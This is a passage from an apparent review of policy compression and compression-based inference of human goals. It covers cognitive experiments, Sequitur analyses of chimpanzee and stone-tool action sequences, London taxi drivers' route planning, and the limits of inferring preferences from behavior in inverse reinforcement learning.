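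ε(0.8e^(−β) + 0.2e^β).

If the bracket is less than 1, B becomes rarer with each round of the calculation until it disappears. The bracket reaches 1 when e^β = 4, so for any β up to ln 4 (about 1.39), the best policy is always to press A.

| β | Presses A when Y appears | Average reward | Policy complexity | Plain softmax presses A when Y appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0.80 | 0 bits | 27% |
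| 2 | 53% | 0.88 | 0.19 bits | 12% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.45 bits | 5% |
| No limit | 0% | 1.00 | 0.72 bits | 0% |

At β = 2, the person still presses A for picture Y more than half the time, although A is never rewarded there. An observer who assumed a plain softmax would wrongly infer that the person prefers A. A plain softmax with β = 2 also earns 0.88 on average, but its policy complexity is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.19 for the compressed policy. The plain softmax makes mistakes equally often on both pictures, whereas the compressed policy makes nearly all of its mistakes on the rare one.

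The best reward available at each level of policy complexity forms a curve called the reward-complexity frontier. Someone who wastes information will fall below it.

### Repeating a choice regardless of reward

People often repeat an action more than its rewards justify, which psychologists call perseveration. The P(a) term could explain this, because it implies that someone with limited capacity should favor whatever they do most often.

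Two sets of data give some support for this. In one, 91 people learned by trial and error which key went with each of three or six pictures. In the other, 1,000 people played a task-switching game on the brain-training platform Lumosity, most of them for thousands of trials. People's average reward correlated at 0.91 and 0.96 with the best possible reward for their policy complexity.

These correlations are weaker evidence of compression than they seem, because each state had only one correct action, so anyone who chose it more often would increase both their reward and their policy complexity. When the states and correct actions are all equally common, even a plain softmax policy is exactly on the frontier. The people with the simplest policies also fell furthest below the frontier, although they should have had the most to gain from compressing well.

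A more demanding test adds a parameter τ to the rule:

π(a|s) ∝ P(a)^τ exp[βQ(s,a)].

Policy compression requires τ = 1, while a plain softmax has τ = 0 and a habit of repeating choices could produce any value. In the two data sets, 89 and 96 percent of people's estimates were between 0.5 and 1.5, and a model that fixed τ at 1 did better than one that let it vary. These results favor compression. However, the analysis estimated P(a) from each person's last five choices, not from their overall behavior, so it may have picked up a brief tendency to repeat recent key presses. A longer window might have given a different τ.

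### Three tasks with three keys

Lai and Gershman designed tasks in which compression and a plain softmax should lead to different choices. In an online experiment, 200 people had to learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Everyone did three tasks, each with a control block and a block that changed one thing. The table shows how behavior in the changed block differed from the control block, with the size of each difference in standard deviations.

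| What changed | Policy complexity | Average reward | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One picture appeared three times as often as each of the others | No reliable difference | Higher (0.34) | Shorter (0.36) |
| One key was correct for every picture | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | Shorter (0.50) |
| People had one second to respond instead of two | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | Shorter (0.88) |

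In the first task, the common picture made up 60 percent of the trials in the changed block. When people made mistakes on the other two pictures, they pressed the common picture's key more often than the other wrong key, although both were rewarded equally often. A plain softmax would not produce this bias, but the bias was small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations). The higher average reward is weaker evidence for compression, because people had more practice with the common picture, which they saw 90 times instead of 30.

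In the second task, two of the pictures had another key that always earned the same reward as the shared one. People preferred the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation, while a plain softmax policy would select the two equally often. The preference was stronger among people with simpler policies (r = −0.82).

But the instructions had mentioned that several pictures could share a correct key. After a key had worked on one picture, it would have been sensible to try it on a new one, and once it was rewarded every time, there was no reason to look for an alternative. This would lead to the same preference even if remembering the picture took no effort.

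In the third task, one key was correct for two of the three pictures. Under time pressure, people pressed it more often for the third picture, where it was only second best. They did not make more of the corresponding mistake on the other two pictures, which they would have done if hurrying had only made them more random. A habit account predicts the same pattern, though, because people should fall back on a familiar response more often when they have little time to think.

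Response time correlated with policy complexity in all six blocks, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. Lai and Gershman suggest that people work out an action from a compressed code one bit at a time, so a more complex policy takes longer to use. The plain softmax model they tested predicts the opposite relation. Differences in effort could also explain the correlation, because people who take more care respond more slowly and get more answers right, and in these tasks more accurate policies are usually more complex.

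Several versions of the compression model fitted the data better than a plain softmax or a model that combined reinforcement learning with working memory. But the researchers fitted choices and response times together and used a different theory of response time for the compression models, so the better fit could come partly from that theory rather than from the P(a) term. None of the rival models included a general habit of repeating keys across pictures, so the comparison can't rule out the habit account.

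Most people also earned less than the frontier allows for their level of complexity. Average policy complexity in the control blocks was similar in all three tasks, and individuals' scores correlated across tasks, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.57. The consistency could reflect a stable limit on memory or just a stable willingness to make an effort, and Lai and Gershman acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish the two.

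A limit on memory also implies that people should rely more on their most frequent action when they have more states to remember. In a reanalysis of data from 40 people, Lai and Gershman found that this bias increased slightly, but not steadily, with the number of pictures.

### Seven keys and a safe option

With only three keys, people can easily consider them all. Liu and Gershman used six pictures and seven keys. Six of the keys each paid 1 for one picture and lost 0.18 for any other. The seventh was a safe key that always paid 0.2, and people lost 1 if they missed the deadline. They saw the correct key for each picture before they started, so the main difficulty was remembering and using this information. Each person did three blocks, with deadlines of half a second, one second and two seconds.

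Pressing the six risky keys at random would earn about 0.02 per trial, so the best policy for someone who ignored the picture was to always press the safe key. People pressed it more when they had less time, and its share of presses rose by more than 30 percentage points between the longest deadline and the shortest. This is some of the clearest evidence against a plain softmax, which with these payoffs predicts safe presses on at most about 15 percent of trials, whatever the value of β.

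The evidence against an effort account is weaker. People might have tried to find the right key and pressed the safe one when they were running out of time. This strategy is close to the optimal one under policy compression, but it requires only a time limit, not a limit on how much information about the picture someone can use.

With longer deadlines, people also pressed a greater variety of keys, which fits Liu and Gershman's idea that people save effort by considering only some of the actions. Considering fewer actions lowers the reward a person can earn, and the loss grows with policy complexity, which is how much information about the state the person uses to choose actions.

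Policy complexity and the number of different keys people pressed correlated at 0.67. Part of this correlation is inevitable because someone who uses N keys can have a policy complexity of at most log₂ N bits. The number of keys pressed is also an imperfect measure of how many a person considered, since someone can consider a key without pressing it.

Most people were fairly close to the frontier. But 13 of the 75 people in the analysis averaged 0.15 or less per trial, so they would have done better by pressing the safe key every time. They pressed six or seven different keys without matching them well to the pictures. Liu and Gershman think these people may not have understood well what each key paid. The researchers had excluded 26 other people who missed at least 20 deadlines, probably including many who found the task hardest.

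### Predicting response times one state at a time

Each extra bit of policy complexity in Liu and Gershman's experiment went with a response about 0.27 seconds slower. Wu and Sims propose a more specific relation, in which the time a choice takes depends on the state:

RT(s) = RT₀ + m Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / P(a)].

RT₀ is the time needed for the movement, and m converts information into time. The sum runs over actions and measures how far the policy in that state departs from the person's usual behavior. Its average over states is the policy complexity.

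In the example with two pictures and β = 2, the sum is 0.09 bits for the common picture and 0.60 bits for the rare one, so the person should respond more slowly to the rare picture, even though they still press the common key for it about half the time. People might also be slower because they have practiced less with the rare picture, so an experiment would have to give them equal practice with both beforehand.

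Wu and Sims tested the idea only on simulated agents, which learned to cross a frozen lake with holes and to walk along a cliff. The model predicted longer response times near the holes, near the goal and on the narrow safe path above the cliff. Agents with a stronger penalty on complexity were faster overall. They also lost less reward when the map changed, although they eventually earned less on the new map. People might also slow down near a cliff, but ordinary caution would be enough to explain that.

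### Planning in an unpredictable world

The term "policy compression" can also refer to something closer to a plain softmax. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, had 300 people move down a tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step. Each chest showed a value from 1 to 9 points. For a third of the people, some chests were "mystery chests" whose labels meant nothing. For another third, the values farther down could change after every move. For the rest, the computer sometimes reversed the direction they chose.

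For all three kinds of uncertainty, the more unpredictable the tree was, the less time people took over their first move and the less their choices depended on the values they saw. In the models that fitted best, people looked the same number of steps ahead at every level of uncertainty and treated the labels as certain, but their β fell as uncertainty increased.

Lei and colleagues interpret the fall in β as policy compression, but their model has no P(a) term. The term would make little difference here, because the chests had random values and left and right were equally good on average. Their results therefore support a plain softmax whose β changes with the situation. A simulation that weighed reward against effort also produced a falling β, so an effort account predicts this result too.

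The fall in β might reflect people discounting the labels rather than reducing their effort. Suppose one chest in four is a mystery chest, worth 5 points on average. A chest labeled x is then worth 0.75x + 1.25 points on average, so a difference of 4 points between two labels is worth only 3. If a person makes this adjustment but the model uses the labels' face values, their β will appear to have fallen by a quarter.

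People still favored higher labels when every chest was a mystery chest, so they did not adjust perfectly. Their faster first moves are better evidence that they put in less effort, although the response-time analysis was exploratory.

### Compressing the goal instead of the policy

People may also need to remember what counts as success. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) had people learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. Instead of points, people received a "goal" image for a correct press and a "nongoal" image for a wrong one. Before each trial, the screen showed which image was the goal.

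In the first experiment, with 54 people, each block had one to four pairs of goal and nongoal images. Learning got worse as the number of pairs increased, even though people needed to remember only one pair at a time. People may have been trying to remember all the goals in the block, or the images may have interfered with one another.

The second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of images constant. Each block had four goal images and four nongoal images, which differed in shape, color and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, a single feature identified the goals, such as whether the shape was filled in. In others, people had to consider all three features. They chose the correct key about 8 percentage points more often when one feature was enough.

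The best policy was just as complex, because people still had to match six pictures to three keys. The amount of information they needed about the pictures therefore can't explain the result. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people reduce a set of goals to a simple rule, which leaves more working memory for learning which key goes with each picture. People who recognized goal images faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in that condition, though better learning could have made the images easier to anticipate.

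An effort account makes much the same prediction, since checking three features takes more work than checking one. People made more errors identifying the goals that needed all three features. They still learned less well in those blocks after the researchers controlled for these errors, but identifying a goal correctly may still have taken more effort. The researchers did not model how people arrive at the simple rule, so the experiment shows the benefit of a simple goal more clearly than it shows compression.

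### Action chunks as a saving on state information

The line cook from the first section, who always plates, sauces, garnishes and serves in that order, has a policy complexity of 2 bits. This seems too high for a routine that probably needs little attention. The formula compares each action with how often the cook does it overall, and doesn't account for the previous action, which already indicates what comes next.

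Lai (2024), in *Policy compression*, describes a conditional version of the theory, in which people can use other information to reduce policy complexity. If that information is the previous action a′, then P(a|a′), how often a follows a′, replaces P(a). For example, if a cook always adds sauce after plating, looking at the plate adds no information, so the conditional policy complexity is zero and the cook loses no reward. Lai reports experiments in which people used action chunks in this way when the order of events was predictable.

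Saving information this way leads to errors when the order is less reliable. Suppose one customer in ten wants no sauce. Checking each customer's preference uses about 0.47 bits of information after each plating. If β is low enough, the best policy is to stop checking and add sauce every time, just as it was best to press A for both pictures. People who run through practiced movements as a unit may be saving information in the same way. But as in the timing experiments, faster responses could also come from predicting the next step without storing a chunk.

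This version of the theory brings policy compression closer to the compression of sequences, but a chunk of this kind is different from a subroutine with a subgoal. Tomov and colleagues point out that a subroutine in reinforcement learning responds to each state along the way, while researchers often define an action chunk as a sequence that runs without checking the state. For example, someone who has stored only "four steps forward, then turn left" will walk into a chair in the way, while someone using a "go to the door" subroutine can walk around it.

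### Simple policies without subgoals

A low-complexity policy doesn't have to be hierarchical. A driver who stays on the same highway for 300 miles takes the same action in nearly every situation. The policy complexity is the same whether the driver divided the trip into stages between gas stations or thought only of the destination.

Dividing a task does not necessarily make the policy simpler, either. Suppose two people take the same routes from a room to several places in a building. One has stored "go to the door" and reuses it on every trip, while the other has memorized each route separately. They take the same actions in the same states, so their policy complexity is identical, even though their stored instructions differ in length.

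An experimenter could distinguish the two people by moving the door. The person with the subroutine could learn the new way to the door on one trip and use it on all the others, while the person with separate routes would have to correct each route.

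## Observations of skilled behavior outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments so far, researchers designed the task and so decided how much repetition it contained. Outside the laboratory, behavior is longer and messier, and the person often has years of practice. It is also closer to what a demonstrator would show an observer, such as a film of a cook at work. Researchers have studied such behavior mainly by compressing records of actions to see how they are structured, and by timing experts as they work through a plan.

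### Turning a record of actions into rules

Researchers often compress a record with Sequitur, an algorithm that Nevill-Manning and Witten designed to find repeated phrases in text, music and other sequences (*Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*). It reads one symbol at a time and rewrites the sequence as a set of rules in which no pair of neighboring symbols appears more than once and every rule is used at least twice.

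Suppose a chimpanzee gathers a nut (G), strikes it (S), eats part of it (E), repositions the rest (R), then strikes and eats again. It starts on a second nut in the same way, which gives the sequence GSERSEGSER. Sequitur processes it as follows:

1. After six actions, the pair SE has appeared twice. Sequitur makes the rule A = SE and rewrites the sequence as GARA.
2. The next three actions add G and another SE, which becomes A. The sequence is now GARAGA, where GA appears twice. Sequitur makes the rule B = GA, which leaves BRAB.
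3. The last action gives BRABR, where BR appears twice. Sequitur makes the rule C = BR, which leaves CAC. Rule B now appears only once, inside C, so Sequitur deletes it and writes out its contents, giving C = GAR.

The final sequence and its two rules take eight symbols instead of ten. The structure is hierarchical because rule C contains rule A.

Sequitur makes a rule for any repeated pair of symbols, even if that saves nothing, so it does not follow the minimum description length principle. Replacing a pair that appears twice removes two symbols from the sequence, but writing the rule adds two.

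Sequitur's rules can also depend on the order of events. In the hypothetical sequence GSEHGSTSE, the chimpanzee changes hands at H and shifts its grip at T. Both GS and SE appear twice, and they overlap in the first three actions. A rule for GS groups the first strike with gathering the nut, while a rule for SE groups it with eating. Either version takes nine symbols, and Sequitur chooses GS only because that pair repeats first. Its choice is therefore not evidence that the chimpanzee groups the strike with gathering rather than with eating.

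### Cracking nuts and making stone tools

Taylor, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, applied Sequitur to the actions of 41 wild chimpanzees cracking nuts in Ivory Coast. Each sequence began when a chimpanzee arrived at an anvil and ended when it left, often after several nuts. The researchers recorded 284 sequences using seven types of action. They dropped 144 that had fewer than eight actions, too few to produce one rule inside another, and analyzed the other 140.

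The recordings used for the human comparison come from Stout, Chaminade and colleagues (2021), *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior*. They show two expert toolmakers making 17 stone tools by ancient methods. Nine were Oldowan tools, simple sharp flakes of a kind that dates back about 2.5 million years. Eight were Acheulean handaxes, which are teardrop-shaped and take more care to make.

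Even a random sequence contains some repetition, so Taylor and colleagues simulated two controls of the same length for each chimpanzee sequence. One consisted of actions drawn at random, with the same overall frequencies as the real ones. The other came from a Markov chain, in which the probability of each action depends only on the action before it. A Markov chain has no hierarchy, so any nesting that Sequitur finds in its output comes from chance and from some actions tending to follow others.

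The table shows the published estimates converted into averages. A rule with no other rule inside it has a depth of 1, and a rule that contains such a rule has a depth of 2.

| Sequences | Actions per rule | Greatest depth in a sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random controls | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Markov controls | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Chimpanzees | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Humans, Oldowan | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Humans, Acheulean | 3.6 | 3.3 |

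Taylor and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees' nut cracking has more hierarchical structure than a Markov chain can produce. The chimpanzees' rules were reliably longer than those of the Markov controls, but only by about a fifth of an action. Neither the number of rules nor depth, the most direct measure of hierarchy, differed reliably.

The researchers also found 29 different rule structures in the chimpanzee sequences, ten of which appeared in neither set of controls. These ten were rare, though, and each real sequence had only one Markov control, so a larger set of simulations might have produced some of the ten.

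*Nonadjacent dependencies and sequential structure of chimpanzee action* provides further evidence by measuring how well one action predicts another several steps later. When repeated actions were accounted for, half of the adult chimpanzees showed such links over longer distances than Markov models did. These links are necessary for hierarchy but can arise without it.

The human sequences had more rules, and deeper ones, than the chimpanzee sequences. However, the human sequences came from only two people and had no simulated controls. The comparison also did not adjust for length, and a longer sequence gives Sequitur more chances to find repeats. The difference in depth between the two types of human tool was too small to be reliable.

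Taylor and colleagues also point out that compressibility is not the same as hierarchy. They show two sequences of 12 actions that Sequitur shortens to six symbols each, but only one of the shortened versions has a rule inside another.

### What makes handaxes compressible

Stout and colleagues had found a much larger difference between the two types of tool when they measured compression directly. Each additional symbol in the compressed sequence corresponded to 7.69 additional actions for Acheulean tools and 2.94 for Oldowan tools. Because Sequitur can make spurious rules from chance repeats, they also tried versions that required a pair to appear four or eight times before making it a rule, and got similar results.

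Nearly all of the difference in compression came from the long runs of light strikes that Acheulean toolmakers use to prepare the edge of the stone before they knock off a flake. When the researchers removed the repeated strikes from the sequences, the difference disappeared.

Experienced toolmakers already described preparing the edge as a distinct step with its own purpose. The analysis identified this step from a list of seven basic actions, as did a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved stages behind the actions. This agreement is encouraging for an observer who relies on compression.

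But Sequitur can also turn simple repetition into a hierarchy. It reduces eight strikes in a row to BB, where B = AA and A = SS. A toolmaker who strikes until the edge looks right has one subgoal and a condition for stopping, and has no reason to think of the strikes in pairs or fours. Sequitur's rules for those groups therefore don't match anything the toolmaker had in mind, though the run as a whole may.

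### Planning routes through London

Licensed London taxi drivers must learn a network of more than 26,000 streets. In their exams, they hear a starting point and a destination and call out the route one street at a time. Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, asked 43 drivers to do the same for up to 12 trips each. The drivers called out 354 routes, averaging 11 streets each. They usually thought in silence for about 14 seconds before naming the first street, then took an average of 1.8 seconds between streets.

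How long the drivers paused between naming streets gives a clue to how they planned. Someone who searched through possible routes one street at a time should be slowest at the beginning, when the most possibilities lie ahead. With only two options at each of 30 streets, there are more than a billion possible sequences. But drivers who first plan which neighborhoods to pass through will have chosen some of the streets along the edges of those neighborhoods before they start to speak, so they should name those streets faster.

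The researchers used results from *What determines a boundary for navigating a complex street network* (Griesbauer, Manley, McNamee and colleagues, 2022) to identify where drivers think the neighborhoods end. In that study, taxi drivers marked the boundaries on a map. They largely agreed on the edges of Soho and Mayfair, but not on many official boundaries, such as those of the City of London.

Drivers named boundary streets faster, and the effect was larger when more drivers agreed on the boundary. They were about 15 percent faster for streets in Soho, the most clearly bounded district. They were about 14 percent slower when the next street required a turn, and 9 percent slower when it was a main road.

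The number of streets still to come had only a small effect on speed. The difference in speed between the first and last streets was about the same on routes of 30 streets as on routes of three. This is strong evidence that the drivers did not search exhaustively during the call-out, but they could have done some searching during the silence beforehand.

The evidence for planning by neighborhood is less secure. Streets that everyone recognizes as boundaries may be the ones drivers know best. The drivers preferred to work in central London, where the researchers recruited them, so familiarity might also explain their faster responses in Soho. In a laboratory experiment with a virtual subway, people were slower at the boundaries between lines. Griesbauer and colleagues suggest this was because those stations offered more options, but a theory that can explain both faster and slower responses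 at boundaries is hard to refute.

Drivers may also use subgoals because of how they learned the city, just as people kept pausing at the breaks they had learned in a finger sequence. Taxi schools teach students to break up a route by stretching a piece of cotton thread across a map between the start and the destination and choosing subgoals near it, often bridges, major roads or boundary streets. The schools do not teach the particular set of boundaries used in the analysis.

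### Which streets drivers plan first

In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues (2025) later analyzed what drivers decide during the silence. They found that drivers make some decisions early, and that the complexity of the possible paths predicts which ones, independently of measures based on the city's physical layout. The analysis covers 43 drivers and 315 periods of silent planning, the same numbers as in the earlier study, so it probably uses the same recordings and is not an independent replication.

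Daniel McNamee, one of the researchers, thinks drivers think of critical junctions first, even distant ones, and fill in the other streets once they start speaking (Champalimaud Foundation, *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies*, 2025). The researchers infer this from response times, since nobody can observe which junction a silent driver is considering. McNamee also says that thinking ahead lets drivers name the streets much faster, but Griesbauer and colleagues found no relation between how long drivers thought beforehand and how quickly they named the streets.

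Taxi drivers' descriptions of their planning give mixed support. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, a hierarchy of goals and subgoals was not a dominant feature of the plans drivers reported, but some drivers did choose the region of the destination first and then plan a route to it.

Griesbauer and colleagues interpret their results as showing that drivers compress their representations of London. But they measured how quickly drivers named streets, not how much drivers had to store. The results fit more directly with a theory that people plan in ways that reduce the effort of planning, because a driver who plans the hardest junctions first has fewer possibilities to consider afterward, whether or not the route has a short description.

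Two results are hard to explain with a simple theory based on short descriptions. Main roads are part of many different routes, so an efficient code would give them short descriptions, yet drivers named them more slowly. Griesbauer and colleagues suggest that main roads require more planning because they lead to more places. Drivers also took longer to name longer streets, according to the Champalimaud Foundation. A street has one name however long it is, so its length should not affect the description, and it doesn't obviously affect the number of options either. Neither theory explains this result without an extra assumption. The researchers suggest that drivers imagine traveling along the street.

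### Regular behavior in a regular world

A tourist who follows a satnav through London could leave the same record as a taxi driver. If the tourist makes many trips, the same bridges and main roads will keep appearing, and Sequitur will turn them into rules. These rules may reflect the layout of the streets rather than anything the tourist had in mind.

The same problem affects the chimpanzee study. Suppose the nuts at one anvil take three strikes each and those at another take six. A chimpanzee that strikes until the nut opens will produce runs of about three strikes at the first anvil and six at the second. The Markov model uses one set of probabilities for all 41 chimpanzees and every nut to determine, after each strike, whether another follows. Its run lengths will vary much more, so Sequitur will find longer repeats in the real sequences than in the controls, even if the chimpanzees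 have stored no chunks.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that repeated strikes may result from a hard nut, a light hammer or a missed blow. They also say that chunking, routine procedures or the mechanics of the body could produce hierarchical sequences without a tree-like plan in the animal's mind.

A better control would be a simulated actor that faces the same situations but has no subroutines. For nut cracking, it would get nuts of the same hardness in the same order and choose each action based on the current state of the nut. For driving, it would make the same trips on the same roads and work out a shortest route anew for each trip, choosing at random between equally short ones. If people's or chimpanzees' behavior is no more compressible than the simulated actor's, the environment is enough to explain the regularity. Any extra compressibility must come from the person or animal,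 although it could reflect a habit, such as taking a favorite road, rather than a subgoal.

The taxi studies allow a more direct test of what drivers represent, because every driver deals with the same streets. Griesbauer and colleagues predicted response times from how widely a separate group of drivers agreed on each boundary. They could instead ask each driver to mark boundaries and then measure that driver's response times on routes. If drivers plan with their own divisions of the city, each driver's response times should fit that driver's own map best. If the boundaries come only from the road network, another driver's map should fit them equally well.

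## Formal conditions for inferring intentions by compression

In compression-based inference, an observer chooses between explanations of the same behavior by comparing the lengths of their descriptions. Bayes' rule shows what must be true of the demonstrator for that choice to be reliable.

### When the observer's confidence is justified

Let H be a decomposition, D the demonstrations and L(H) the number of bits it takes to describe H. The probability of the decomposition given the behavior is

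P(H|D) ∝ P(D|H) × 2^(−L(H)).

This is the minimum description length rule again, but it also shows how confident the observer should be. Each extra bit of total description length halves a decomposition's probability.

An observer is well calibrated if the conclusions they hold with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. This happens if the observer's code matches the demonstrators, meaning that a share 2^(−L(H)) of them use decomposition H, and those who use H produce the behavior D with probability P(D|H).

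For example, suppose that among 800 cooks, 200 use decomposition A (a 2-bit description) and 100 use decomposition B (3 bits). The A cooks produce a certain sequence of actions half the time, the B cooks always produce it, and nobody else does. The sequence then comes from 100 A cooks and 100 B cooks. The formula correctly gives each decomposition a probability of 50 percent, which doesn't help identify the one a particular cook used.

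A perfect match therefore doesn't guarantee an answer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) makes a similar point about inferring what people value. Even with a correct model of a person, an observer can learn no more about the person's values than the mutual information between those values and the person's policy.

The shortest decomposition can also be wrong when an alternative is nearly as short. A decomposition that is one bit shorter than its only alternative is right 67 percent of the time, and one that is seven bits shorter is right 99 percent of the time. With many alternatives, the shortest can be improbable even if it is clearly shorter than each of the others. If one decomposition takes 10 bits and ten others take 12 bits each, the shortest has a probability of only 29 percent. If all ten of the others include a stop at a café as a subgoal and the shortest does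 not, the observer should be 71 percent confident that the café was a subgoal. An observer who wants to know about a particular subgoal should therefore add up the probabilities of all the decompositions that contain it.

The matching condition is much more specific than the claim that people favor short descriptions. If everyone always used the shortest decomposition, an observer who saw that one decomposition was two bits shorter than the alternative would be only 80 percent confident in it, even though it would always be the right one. This underconfidence is harmless, but other mismatches can lead the observer to the wrong conclusion.

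### When the observer has the wrong code

Suppose two decompositions, A and B, explain a demonstration equally well. The observer's code gives A 10 bits and B 12 bits, so the observer considers A four times as likely. But the demonstrator knows a routine that appears in B, so B takes only 8 bits in the demonstrator's code, while A still takes 10. If people choose according to their own codes, the demonstrator is four times as likely to have chosen B as A.

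| Whose code | Length of A | Length of B | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The observer's | 10 bits | 12 bits | 80% |
| The demonstrator's | 10 bits | 8 bits | 20% |

The observer is 80 percent confident in something that happens 20 percent of the time. A standard way to score such judgments is to take −log₂ of the probability that the observer gave to the right answer, so lower scores are better. This observer averages 1.92 bits. Someone who ignored the demonstration and gave each answer a probability of 50 percent would score 1 bit, and someone with the demonstrator's code would average 0.72 bits.

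Mismatches like this are probably common, because the shortest description of a sequence can depend on what a person has practiced, as in the model of how people remember melodies.

More demonstrations help only if A and B predict different actions. Suppose each demonstration favors B by half a bit. After 20 demonstrations, B has gained 10 bits, which outweighs the observer's initial 2-bit preference for A. An error in P(D|H) is more serious than a wrong initial preference because it recurs with every demonstration. If the observer's model of how B cooks behave is wrong by one bit each time, the half bit in favor of B becomes half a bit in favor of A. After 20 demonstrations, the observer is further from the truth than at the start and considers A about 4,000 times as likely as B.

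### Why simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone isn't enough to determine what a person wants. For example, a cook who salts the soup twice every day may like salty soup, or may want mild soup and keep forgetting the first pinch.

They represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R measures how much the person values each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer already knows the person's policy π in every possible state, so watching for longer would add nothing. The task is to find the right pair among the pairs for which p(R) = π.

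Every reward function is compatible with a person's observed behavior. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and always returns the person's policy π, so the pair fits the behavior perfectly. Whatever course of action an observer then chooses on the person's behalf, the observer can't rule out a reward function under which that choice would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

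The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they list three pairs that are always among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the cook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no preferences at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
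| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do, and always picks the worst option |

All three are simple because they are easy to build from the policy. Suppose the shortest description of the cook's policy takes 1,000 bits, and each conversion between a policy and a pair takes 10 more. The three pairs then take at most 1,010 bits each. No pair can take fewer than 990 bits, because applying its planner to its reward function would then describe the policy in under 1,000. So the pair that the cook's friends would recognize can be at most 20 bits shorter than these three, and it could be hundreds of bits longer.

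If a planner p produces the policy with reward function R, then a planner that minimizes reward wherever p maximizes it also produces the policy with the opposite reward function, −R. The two pairs are about equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the cook likes salt or hates it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the realistic pair is longer than these artificial ones. It would have to describe the person's biases, specifying, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating biases from preferences.

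This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If people act by planning toward goals, the realistic pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Even a lead of 20 bits amounts to odds of about a million to one. So the result shows that simplicity can fail to give the right answer, but not that it always will. The problem of opposite goals is harder to escape. An instruction to find the lowest value can be as short as one to find the highest, so the two pairs could be exactly the same length.

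### Replies to the argument

An observer could choose a programming language because it makes the realistic pair short, but that choice would add an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the result fails in some languages, and they assume a language in which the simple conversions above are short.

Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help either, because a planner that simply follows the policy runs as quickly as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer could combine them, using one pair in some states and another elsewhere.

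A more promising reply is to look at how the person makes decisions. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money, or to lose in order to flatter him. If she wants to win, she judges her chances from the cards and calls if her chances are good. If she wants to lose, she judges her chances from Bob's confidence and calls if they are poor. She calls either way, but anyone who could see which information she used, and knew what it meant to her, could tell which goal she had.

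The pauses of London taxi drivers provide a little evidence that an observer who considers response times as well as routes may be able to distinguish decompositions that produce the same route.

Otherwise, the observer has to assume something about people that behavior can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann think we all make such assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want. For example, most of us assume that people usually try to get what they want, which rules out the cook who hates everything. Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behavior, usually assumes something stronger, that people choose well apart from random errors.

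*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an observer can identify the reward function exactly if they know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state (for example, if they know that doing nothing is always worth zero). This knowledge fixes the zero point of the reward function, but it can't replace an assumption about planning, because a policy worth zero under R is also worth zero under −R.

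*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exactly how much ambiguity remains under several common models of behavior and which errors in those models an observer can tolerate. It concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Does the argument apply to subgoals?

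For any set of subgoals, there is a planner that ignores them and produces the same behavior. For example, a tourist who follows a satnav across a bridge to a hotel may be aiming for the bridge and then the hotel, or may just be doing what the satnav says. An observer can prefer the first explanation only by assuming that people plan toward places.

Compression-based methods build in such an assumption. Solway and colleagues, for example, define a subroutine's subgoal as the state where it ends. So finding the right unit of behavior doesn't establish that the person was aiming for the state where the unit ends. In the experiment by Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel, the best-fitting model put one of the required targets in the middle of a movement, not at its end.

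Opposite goals are less of a problem when the observer is inferring subgoals. The observer often knows the final goal, such as getting to the hotel, and it would be odd to explain an efficient trip by saying that the person wanted to avoid the bridge but kept crossing it. Mistakes about subgoals may also matter less. An observer who wrongly thinks a cook is aiming to fill the pot can still help make dinner, while one who gets the cook's tastes backward will ruin it. However, a wrong subgoal becomes a problem when the situation changes. If the bridge closes, someone who was aiming for it needs a new plan, while someone who was following the satnav only needs the satnav to update.

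### Habits that look like preferences

A person with limited policy complexity can seem to prefer a habitual action. In the two-picture example (β = 2), the person pressed A more often than B for the rare picture Y, although only B earned a reward for that picture.

If the observer knows that the person is compressing, they can correct for it. Dividing the policy-compression formula for A by the one for B and taking logarithms gives

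ln[π(A|Y) / π(B|Y)] = β[Q(Y,A) − Q(Y,B)] + ln[P(A) / P(B)].

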